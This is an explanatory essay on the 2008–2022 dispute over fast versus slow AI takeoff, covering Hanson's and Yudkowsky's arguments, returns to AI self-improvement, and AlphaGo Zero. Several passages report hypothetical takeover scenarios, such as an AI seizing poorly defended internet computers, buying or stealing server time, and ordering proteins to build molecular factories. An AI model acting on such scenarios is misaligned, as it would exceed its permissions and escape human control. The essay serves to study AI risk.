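# The fast versus slow AI takeoff dispute, 2013 to 2022

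## What is takeoff, and what was left unsettled in 2008?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the change in the world that accompanies it. Human-level AI here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of that work. Some researchers expect a fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", in which one system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world when earlier AI has hardly changed it. Others expect a slow takeoff, in which AI improves continuously and has already transformed the economy by the time any system far surpasses people. Both views are consistent with AGI arriving soon or late. Estimates of when it will arrive are called timelines.

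Both views build on an idea from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work "could design even better machines". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the term "intelligence explosion" to this passage. The term refers to a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Such an explosion is one possible cause of a takeoff. Believing in it does not commit anyone to fast takeoff, and several of the best-known defenders of slow takeoff believe in it.

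Four people are central to the dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, is the chief advocate of fast takeoff. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, was the first to argue against him at length. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, published the standard case for slow takeoff in 2018, while at OpenAI.

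### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky stopped

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in posts on *Overcoming Bias*, their shared blog at the time, in November and December 2008. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander, one of the readers, puts the audience in the thousands. MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

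Yudkowsky expected one project with a better design to get far ahead of everyone else by having its AI improve itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, opens with Yudkowsky's summary of his view. He predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours, ending in a system that could quickly produce technology people would need decades to develop. In the post *Hard Takeoff*, he argued from history. Natural selection worked on brains in much the same way for millions of years, and brains improved at a steady or mildly accelerating pace. Human brains then stayed roughly constant while they worked on knowledge, and knowledge grew exponentially or faster. An AI that repeatedly rewrote its own design would be using its knowledge to improve the mind that produces it, a process called recursive self-improvement. Interest is a simple comparison.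 A fixed sum that pays a constant return yields y = mt, a straight line, while reinvested returns obey dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought a whole chain of such loops would either fizzle, like a compiler that can speed itself up once but not again, or run away. Growth at a pace people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he thought that unlikely.

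Hanson expected many firms, a large stock of accumulated knowledge and a great number of specialised parts to keep any one system from outpacing the rest of the world. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that the plan could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had set out to build tools for building better tools and demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a wide community of builders and users. He took the same view of AI. If systems improve mainly by gathering "content", small modular pieces of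 knowledge and skill that firms can trade and copy, then the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any single project pulling far ahead. One team's discovery could separate it from the rest only if "architecture", the overall design, mattered a great deal. Even twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough.

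The 2008 debate ended without agreement. Hanson asked what evidence there was for a dense run of powerful architectural insights. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is mostly architecture, but conceded that he had so far done little on the blog to argue for this. They also distrusted each other's methods. Hanson wanted growth models that economists had tested over decades. Yudkowsky replied that economists had tested them only on human beings, and that treating future AIs as cheaper people ignored minds that were bigger, faster or redesigned. By 8 December he was writing that he felt burned by the conversation and doubted they would finish it. A public debate in 2011 did not settle the matter either. In his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to frame the question of returns so that evidence could help answer it. The AI of 2008 had provided very little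 such evidence, and both men were extrapolating from evolution, economic history and earlier software to a kind of system nobody had built.

### Four questions under one name

Part of the trouble was that they were arguing about several things at once, and people have used the phrase "fast versus slow" for all of them ever since.

Yudkowsky spoke of a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, but he wrote near the end of the debate that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. He had chosen the short figure partly by counting in computer steps. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered this a narrow range among the possible speeds, so he thought an AI would probably finish in less than a week or take more than a century. The argument is weak because it assumes that nothing ties the process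 to human time, when human researchers do the work in the early stages. Hanson thought history gave reason to watch for a transition, some time in the next century and lasting several years, to economic growth a hundred to a thousand times faster than today's. In the future he considered likeliest, where computer emulations of human brains do the work, he guessed that the economy would double every week to month. Alexander's summary, that Hanson expected something gradual like the Industrial Revolution, is fair about the mechanism but could mislead about the speed.

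Whether progress jumps is a separate question. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and it need not involve self-improvement. In one of Yudkowsky's examples in *Hard Takeoff*, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it only ten times better at improving itself, its progress would speed up sharply because of the added computing power. Growth can also be both smooth and very fast, as with an exponential that has a short doubling time. So evidence that AI advances without jumps does not by itself show that people will have long to react.

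Hanson thought the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project or the whole economy drives the growth. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage describing the scenario he doubts, in which one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in software architecture. In 2008 he had tried to list what determines how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. The gap widens when a design depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins help a competitor win again. Leaks of information, common standards and dependence on suppliers narrow it. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers, a difference Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.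 Yudkowsky accepted the list but gave most weight to a factor he added, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

Hanson kept to his view in later years. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), he drew a comparison with Google, whose software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He thought intelligence was probably fragmented in the same way, so that an insight in one area would not put an AI ahead in all of them. The comparison fails if one general skill underlies most of the others, because a lead in that skill would then carry over.

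Yudkowsky told Hanson, almost in passing, that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other than that AIs as a group will not outrun people. In an economy of evenly matched AI firms, none would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world, but humans might still have very little say. Hanson answered that the AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to undermine those institutions by turning on humans.

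The last unsettled question was how much AI would change the world before the critical moment. Hanson read Yudkowsky as predicting that an AI would go from weak and unnoticed to unstoppable, with no stage at which others could see the danger and destroy it. When Yudkowsky allowed that a foom might take two years, Hanson pointed out that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to act. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Neither man pursued the exchange, which took up three sentences of comments under a blog post, but ten years later Christiano made the question the centre of the dispute.

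People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, compares several people's views, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher. Four of its rows follow.

| View | Large changes in the world first? | Intelligence explosion? | One project suddenly ahead of everyone else combined? | Can one project end up dominant? |
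|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

Kokotajlo's row is the most instructive because he agrees with Christiano that the world will change first and that no project will leap ahead overnight, but with Yudkowsky that a single project may still come out on top. Hanson's entry is uncertain because he denied that one system would grow much faster than everything around it, but never that an economy run on AI would grow faster than ours. Christiano clearly accepted an explosion. The page quotes him calling it "very likely" and adding that he agreed with the central thesis of Yudkowsky's 2013 report.

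### What "slow" means

Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, lists his three classes: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). He chose these lengths because they allow different responses. In his formula, the rate of improvement equals the effort going into making the system smarter (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of making it smarter (recalcitrance). He expected effort to rise as the system attracted investment, and to rise faster after the crossover, the point at which most of the effort comes from the system itself. Since he expected the difficulty to stay level or fall, he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Grace, who later studied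 the history of technological jumps, set out the argument in ten steps and said she did not think it held. She identified the most controversial step as the assumption that strong effort before the crossover would either produce explosive growth or mean that the crossover was near.

Christiano measures takeoff differently, by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff can meet this test and still be over in a few years. Bostrom would call such a takeoff moderate, and so would some of Christiano's first readers, who told him that "slow" made them think of robots living among people for decades while institutions adapted at leisure. Yudkowsky's two-year foom is also moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it is fast on Christiano's, provided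 that earlier AI had little effect on the economy.

Bostrom's and Christiano's scales can rank the same two takeoffs in opposite orders. If improving AI doubles world output over four years, and the first system to match people at every kind of intellectual work becomes superintelligent three days later, Christiano would call the takeoff slow. Bostrom measures the time from human level to superintelligence, so the same takeoff falls in his fastest category. (Christiano expected months rather than years between AI that is better than people at everything and the explosive end of the process.) If instead an AGI appears in a world AI has barely changed, and one laboratory quietly spends three years making it superintelligent, the takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and fast on Christiano's.

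Measuring takeoff in clock time is also difficult if progress is continuous, because there is no clear moment to start from. Someone who pictures AGI as a distinct invention can date the start of takeoff to the day it first runs, but there is no such day if AI gradually passes people at one task after another. If the world economy doubled in sixteen years, then in eight, then four, then two, someone with this gradual picture could describe the takeoff as lasting decades or two years. Writers have since proposed other pairs of terms, including smooth and sharp, and long and short, but these overlap in the same way, since a smooth takeoff may also be short. In the debate that developed after 2018, "slow" usually has Christiano's meaning, in which a slow takeoff may leave governments and companies only a few years to respond.

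## Does intelligence reinvested in building better intelligence bring growing returns?

I. J. Good assumed that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Whether they would depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI, or a whole economy of AIs, gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. In the 93-page report, he makes his fullest case for a fast takeoff and calls for someone with economic training to replace arguments like his with explicit models.

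He started with a nuclear reactor because it is a simpler process to understand. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. When k is below 1, a burst of neutrons dies away. One neutron leads to k more, those lead to k², and the total is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k), which is 2 for k = 0.5 and 1,000 for k = 0.999. At k = 1 the sum grows without limit, and above 1 the neutrons multiply with every round. Fermi had calculated that adding the 57th layer of bricks, which was much like the others, would raise k above 1.

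The pile ran at k = 1.0006. Its neutron output doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold in fourteen doublings. The team could control it because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, k was 0.9946 for the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the late ones. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. A doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in either case (1.0006^1,155 ≈ 2), but the rounds are much shorter without the late neutrons.

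The same two quantities matter for AI: how much each improvement adds to the next, and how long that takes. An AI that rewrites its own code benefits sooner than one that has to wait for new chip factories. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Fermi understood neutrons, so he did not have to rely on the output graph continuing as before, but nobody understood intelligence nearly so well.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

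Yudkowsky described three scenarios, which he saw as points on a spectrum. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for this scenario is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, and that programmers find the easy improvements first. Suppose an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w). If it adds that gain to its effort, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting from w = 1,000, with natural logarithms, the successive gains are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, after which they stay the same to three decimal places. Engineers in such a world might build an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million such AIs would achieve only slightly more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people.

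In an "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and it is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds. On this view, there is no reason to expect anything different when some of those agents are AIs. The first AIs are expensive and do little of the world's thinking, so growth speeds up gradually as they become cheaper, and no single AI contributes more than a small share of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

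In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. Yudkowsky repeated his argument from 2008 that people have reinvested only in knowledge, whereas an AI could also improve the mind that produces it. He added that human evolution showed no sign of brains becoming steadily harder to improve, a claim that later critics disputed. He illustrated his argument with a story in which an AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, until it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. The protein part of the story now looks wrong, because DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program, largely solved structure prediction in 2020 and molecular factories did not follow.

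### Bigger, faster or more numerous minds

An AI with spare resources could use them to run on more hardware, think faster, copy itself or improve its design. Yudkowsky guessed that copying would bring the lowest returns and better design the highest, with more hardware and faster thinking in between ("quantity < (size, speed) < quality").

Yudkowsky's best data on computing power came from chess. As computing power grows exponentially, a fixed program can look ahead by a steadily increasing number of moves, and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises by steady amounts. Taken alone, this supports the fizzle. But the programs themselves also improved. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, a fifth of the computing power. A player with a 500-point lead can expect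 to score about 95% in a match. Yudkowsky concluded that better algorithms would matter more than hardware, although each raises the value of the other. An innovation that costs a million dollars and improves everything a company does by 1% is a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, extra hardware might make an AI's own improvements worthwhile and so push k from below 1 to above it. He thought this possible but saw almost no way to estimate the odds.

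Faster thinking appeals to the imagination because physics leaves so much room for it. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and Yudkowsky calculated that thought could physically run at least a million times faster, which is fast enough to do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Thinking faster also helps more than adding researchers when one discovery has to wait for another. Intel, for example, does not double its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast. A fast thinker still has to wait for experiments, and Yudkowsky agreed that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mostly by telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the scarcer resource in most fields. Yudkowsky expected a fast AI to work on getting better instruments, and conceded that building them might slow it down,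 as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. He did not expect hardware speed to be a main cause of an intelligence explosion.

To illustrate the effect of adding more minds, Yudkowsky used a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and Kasparov won after four months. The crowd played much better than its best members would have individually, but still lost to one player. In a later footnote, Yudkowsky admitted that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussions during the game, which weakens the example considerably.

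Yudkowsky saw the same poor scaling in science. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out, or they may have to come one after another, so that extra people cannot speed them up much. Either would hold back a population of AIs as well. Yudkowsky preferred to blame human institutions and the limits of human communication, which need not affect an AI that can copy a skill from one machine to another. He also noted that most people are not scientists, and that scientists sleep, spend years in school and duplicate each other's work. He therefore thought a well-funded project might be able to buy enough computing power to match what humanity applies to a given research problem. Much of his case depends on this judgement, and he said himself that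 the sociology of science was not his field.

### The case against extending old curves

Hanson preferred tested models, so he counted perhaps four earlier transitions to faster growth, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and asked what a fifth would look like if it resembled them. Psychologists call this way of predicting from similar past cases the outside view. For example, people estimate more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they think through this year's plans.

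Yudkowsky objected by drawing on the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas explained why a well-known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had broken down. Economists had observed the trade-off while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. According to the critique, a regularity may fail when the conditions behind it change, so forecasters need to model the underlying causes.

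Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every eighteen months. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought that if human engineers double the speed of chips every eighteen months, engineers who run on those chips ought to do better. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine because the engineers would think twice as fast, and the one after four and a half, so that speed would become infinite after 36 months. He did not believe the figure, since physical limits would intervene. But doubling would continue to take eighteen months only if chip design became harder at exactly the rate at which the designers sped up, and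 he saw no reason to expect that.

He also complained that everyone who used the outside view picked a different set of past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which gave a success rate of zero.

The argument shows that an old curve can be misleading but does not provide a new one. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to scarce data, and that his own reasoning gave only the direction of the effect, not its size. He argued that faster, larger and better-designed minds should all increase growth, so Hanson's estimates, which came from a model of copied human minds, were probably too low. Hanson, who had read a draft, replied that omitting these factors from a model did not mean he thought them negligible, since every model must omit important things.

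### One project or the whole economy

High returns to intelligence do not by themselves put one project ahead. Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge compounds, the most advanced country does not keep pulling further ahead. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3% because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees, by contrast, never caught up with human ancestors because the genetic improvements did not pass between the species. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's announcement of the report raised a similar objection, that if investment worked like a chain reaction, whoever had the highest rate of return should by now dominate the Earth, and one reply was that humans arguably do.

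Yudkowsky described two extremes. In the local case, a few secretive projects build AIs so different from one another that they cannot exchange improvements. One project finds an algorithm that takes it past k = 1, and its seven-day lead becomes too large to close because so much happens in the last stage. In the global case, there are many similar AIs, and an AI with a good idea earns more by selling it than by keeping it, so those that fall behind can catch up cheaply. Biological humans could still lose out, because new mental algorithms would not transfer to their brains.

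Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected very high returns. If a trick turned an AI into a superintelligence five seconds after someone found it, no competitor would be likely to find it within the same five seconds. The number of projects and how readily they share ideas would then hardly matter. The argument weakens quickly as the five seconds stretch into months, because ideas have time to spread between projects. Yudkowsky admitted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him some way towards the global case.

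In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson wrote that he still could not see how one small project could outgrow everyone else. He pointed out that the rest of the world is also trying as hard as it can to improve software. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, that helps the project's competitors nearly as much as the project. Secrecy would stop them from copying its ideas, but it would also deprive the project of the income it needs to grow.

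This rested on his older view that intelligence is made up of many specialised parts, so there is no one place to improve it. He compared the foom story to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine on hearing that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square, but industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

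One way to frame the disagreement is to ask how many copies of von Neumann it would take to match the rest of the world's output in AI research. If fewer than ten would be enough, one project could plausibly pull ahead once it had an AI with von Neumann's ability. Someone who thinks, like Hanson, that research ability consists of thousands of separate skills will expect the number to be very large. Neither man could measure it in 2014.

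### Can one number describe intelligence?

Other critics doubted that k would be constant. In a simple chain reaction k stays the same from round to round, but the returns to intelligence might be high below the human level and low above it, or the reverse. They might also differ between subjects, since an AI can check its own work in mathematics or programming within seconds but in biology may have to wait for cells to grow. An average k above 1 would then be little help in predicting whether an AI could get past the stretch where returns were lowest. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection. After listing a dozen historical cases, some with exponential returns and some with much weaker ones, he concluded that no single law covered them all, and that intelligence and real-world power must depend on several kinds of investment at once.

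The right unit of measurement is also unclear. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a chess program's Elo rating. Measured in points, the returns are logarithmic and seem to peter out. But under the Elo formula, a lead of d points gives odds of winning of 10^(d/400), so 60 points multiply the odds against a given opponent by about 1.41. The odds therefore grow as the square root of computing power, which is a much better return from the same games. Whether intelligence has diminishing returns depends on what output is measured. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to reach narrow goals in many fields using few resources, but he admitted that this did not correspond very directly to anything in the historical record. He suggested working with observable quantities.

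### What became of the proposal

Yudkowsky wanted people to state their positions as curves that could be tested against history. Each side would first write down how it thought output depends on investment, and say which past observations ruled out the alternatives. Someone who held that every equal step in intelligence needs ten times the hardware would have to explain why human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. The next stage was to put the curves into a common format, so that readers could see which assumptions led to which outcome. The most ambitious stage was to build a model broad enough to include something close to the truth, give simpler curves more weight, and update on the historical evidence to get probabilities.

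He thought the project would take at least a doctoral thesis, and that MIRI might pay for it. He expected a few rough yes-or-no answers at best, one of them being that AI would go foom. He also admitted that if a model indicated that AI would not go foom, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

Nobody seems to have carried the plan through. Hoffman made one of the partial attempts in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. Hoffman began with an AI whose intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to I^α. If α is 0, the AI improves by the same amount each year, and if α is between 0 and 1, it speeds up, but less than exponentially. At α = 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Hoffman then let the AI choose between improving its own algorithms and earning money to buy hardware. If software and hardware count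 equally, the AI does best to divide its effort equally between them, and its progress then depends partly on the economy around it. The model makes part of the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson precise, but Hoffman did not test it against the historical cases Yudkowsky collected.

Economists and AI researchers later studied the narrower question of returns to research on AI software, which they write as r = λ/β. Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If research effort keeps doubling, software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of effort. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips and r = 1.2, doubling the AI workforce eventually makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, and each doubling comes sooner than the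 last. With r = 0.8, the factor is 1.74 and progress slows down. This threshold differs from Yudkowsky's, because a nuclear pile with a constant k above 1 grows at a steady exponential rate. Software grows that way when r = 1, and its growth rate rises when r is above 1.

Most estimates of r are above 1, but they are uncertain. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), called a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed so far, but described its evidence for runaway software progress as inconclusive. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else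 got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill cautioned in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that their ranges extend to both sides of 1 and that the data on research inputs and outputs are poor. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the acceleration. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. One of their models gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. The other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gives an elasticity of about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without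 extra computing power. Whitfill and Wu could not tell which model was right. They had only 27 observations, and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that automation had not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

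## What did AlphaGo Zero show?

When Yudkowsky wrote his 2013 report, his best data on machine skill came from chess programs that people had designed and tuned by hand. In October 2017, he and Hanson got a new case to argue about when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced a program that had taught itself Go. Go is a board game with far too many possible positions for the search methods that had worked for chess.

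AlphaGo Zero was the fourth in a line of programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives Elo ratings for all four. GPUs are graphics processors that also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designs for neural networks.

| Program | Best-known result | Learned from human games? | Hardware for playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
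| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

For comparison, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, put Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, at about 1,900.

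The first two versions used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search simulates 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. This gives new move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p. The program plays a game against itself in this way and records the winner, z. Training then moves p towards π and v towards z by minimising (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

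Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million practice games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The rating of 5,185 belongs to a second, larger network that trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

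DeepMind did supply some knowledge: the rules, the scoring system, the board layout and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. AlphaGo Zero could play on four TPUs, but training it took 64 GPUs to update the network, plus the machines that played the practice games.

### The 2017 exchange

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence for his side. Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies mattered more than architecture. But the program improved when DeepMind discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and it needed very few components from other companies. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's unusual skill at using published ideas.

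He also stressed that in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind had little reason to go on playing people. Most of his argument in 2008 had been about self-improvement, but this rise looked like a foom without it. The training loop somewhat resembles self-improvement, since a better network produces better practice games, which produce a better network. But engineers wrote the learning procedure, and it stayed the same throughout. Nor did the improvement keep accelerating. The smaller network passed AlphaGo Lee in a day and a half, while the larger one finished 1,446 Elo points above it after 40 days.

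Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries. He argued that critics could stay calm only by assuming that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast AI could learn only slowly and could not quickly absorb from people. He wanted them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and admitted that he would not have predicted it and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his own views. If so, the result supports his general outlook more than his skill at forecasting. In 2021 he recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol and that he had not disagreed.

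Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and Go is only one task. He said computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as procedures for sorting lists and linear regression for making predictions, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot within a single tool, but said programmers solve most problems by combining tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main work. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates AI might take centuries to reach human-level breadth.

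Hanson fairly described the view he rejected. On that view, once there are enough simple tools, a few obvious combinations might do almost every job, and the team that found the last tool would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. He admitted that neither side could easily prove its case. When a reader complained that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence at all, he described it as the difference between having N such tools and N + 1.

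This argument makes Hanson's position hard to disprove, because he could treat any narrow success as one more tool. A reader who leaned towards his side suggested two findings that would count against it: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Yudkowsky's view would be weaker if broad ability turned out to need a different specialised part for each kind of work.

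Within two months, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, a more general version of the method. DeepMind applied it to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), giving it only the rules of each game. AlphaZero was broader than most game programs, although DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The method needs a perfect simulation of the task and a clear winner, which few jobs provide. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see everything, needed human games to get started.

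### How much did human knowledge and a single laboratory matter?

The ratings allow a rough test of Yudkowsky's point about discarded knowledge. AlphaGo Master had the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and used features that people had designed. It was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which is about three quarters of AlphaGo Zero's total gain over AlphaGo Lee. Starting without human knowledge can therefore account for at most the remaining 327 points, and some of those may come from differences in training. Human knowledge of Go had become unnecessary, but using it had not limited the program's strength much.

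Architecture mattered, as Yudkowsky said. Silver and colleagues swapped parts of the old and new designs and trained each version on the same games. Using a residual network, a newer type, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. But the residual design came from published research on image recognition. This sharing of ideas between laboratories fits Hanson's account of progress, and it makes a long lead harder to keep.

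DeepMind had a large lead, but it was short. By January 2016 a Facebook team of one or two people had used neural networks to bring a Go program to a solid amateur level, and another program, Zen, had briefly ranked higher on a popular server. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a program that copied DeepMind's method and won all its test games against professionals. A lead of this length would have given the wider economy time to catch up in Hanson's scenario, but not in Yudkowsky's, where the last stage takes days.

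### Was Go a break in the trend?

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that progress in several areas of computing was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Christiano used its Go data when he and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021. He first estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about five or six years ahead of schedule, then did the calculation in Elo points. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best was about 3,200 points above the 2012 level, which is sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and something more because ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top. His final guess was still about ten years, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". This is a discontinuity on the usual definition, although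 Christiano doubted its importance more than anyone else did.

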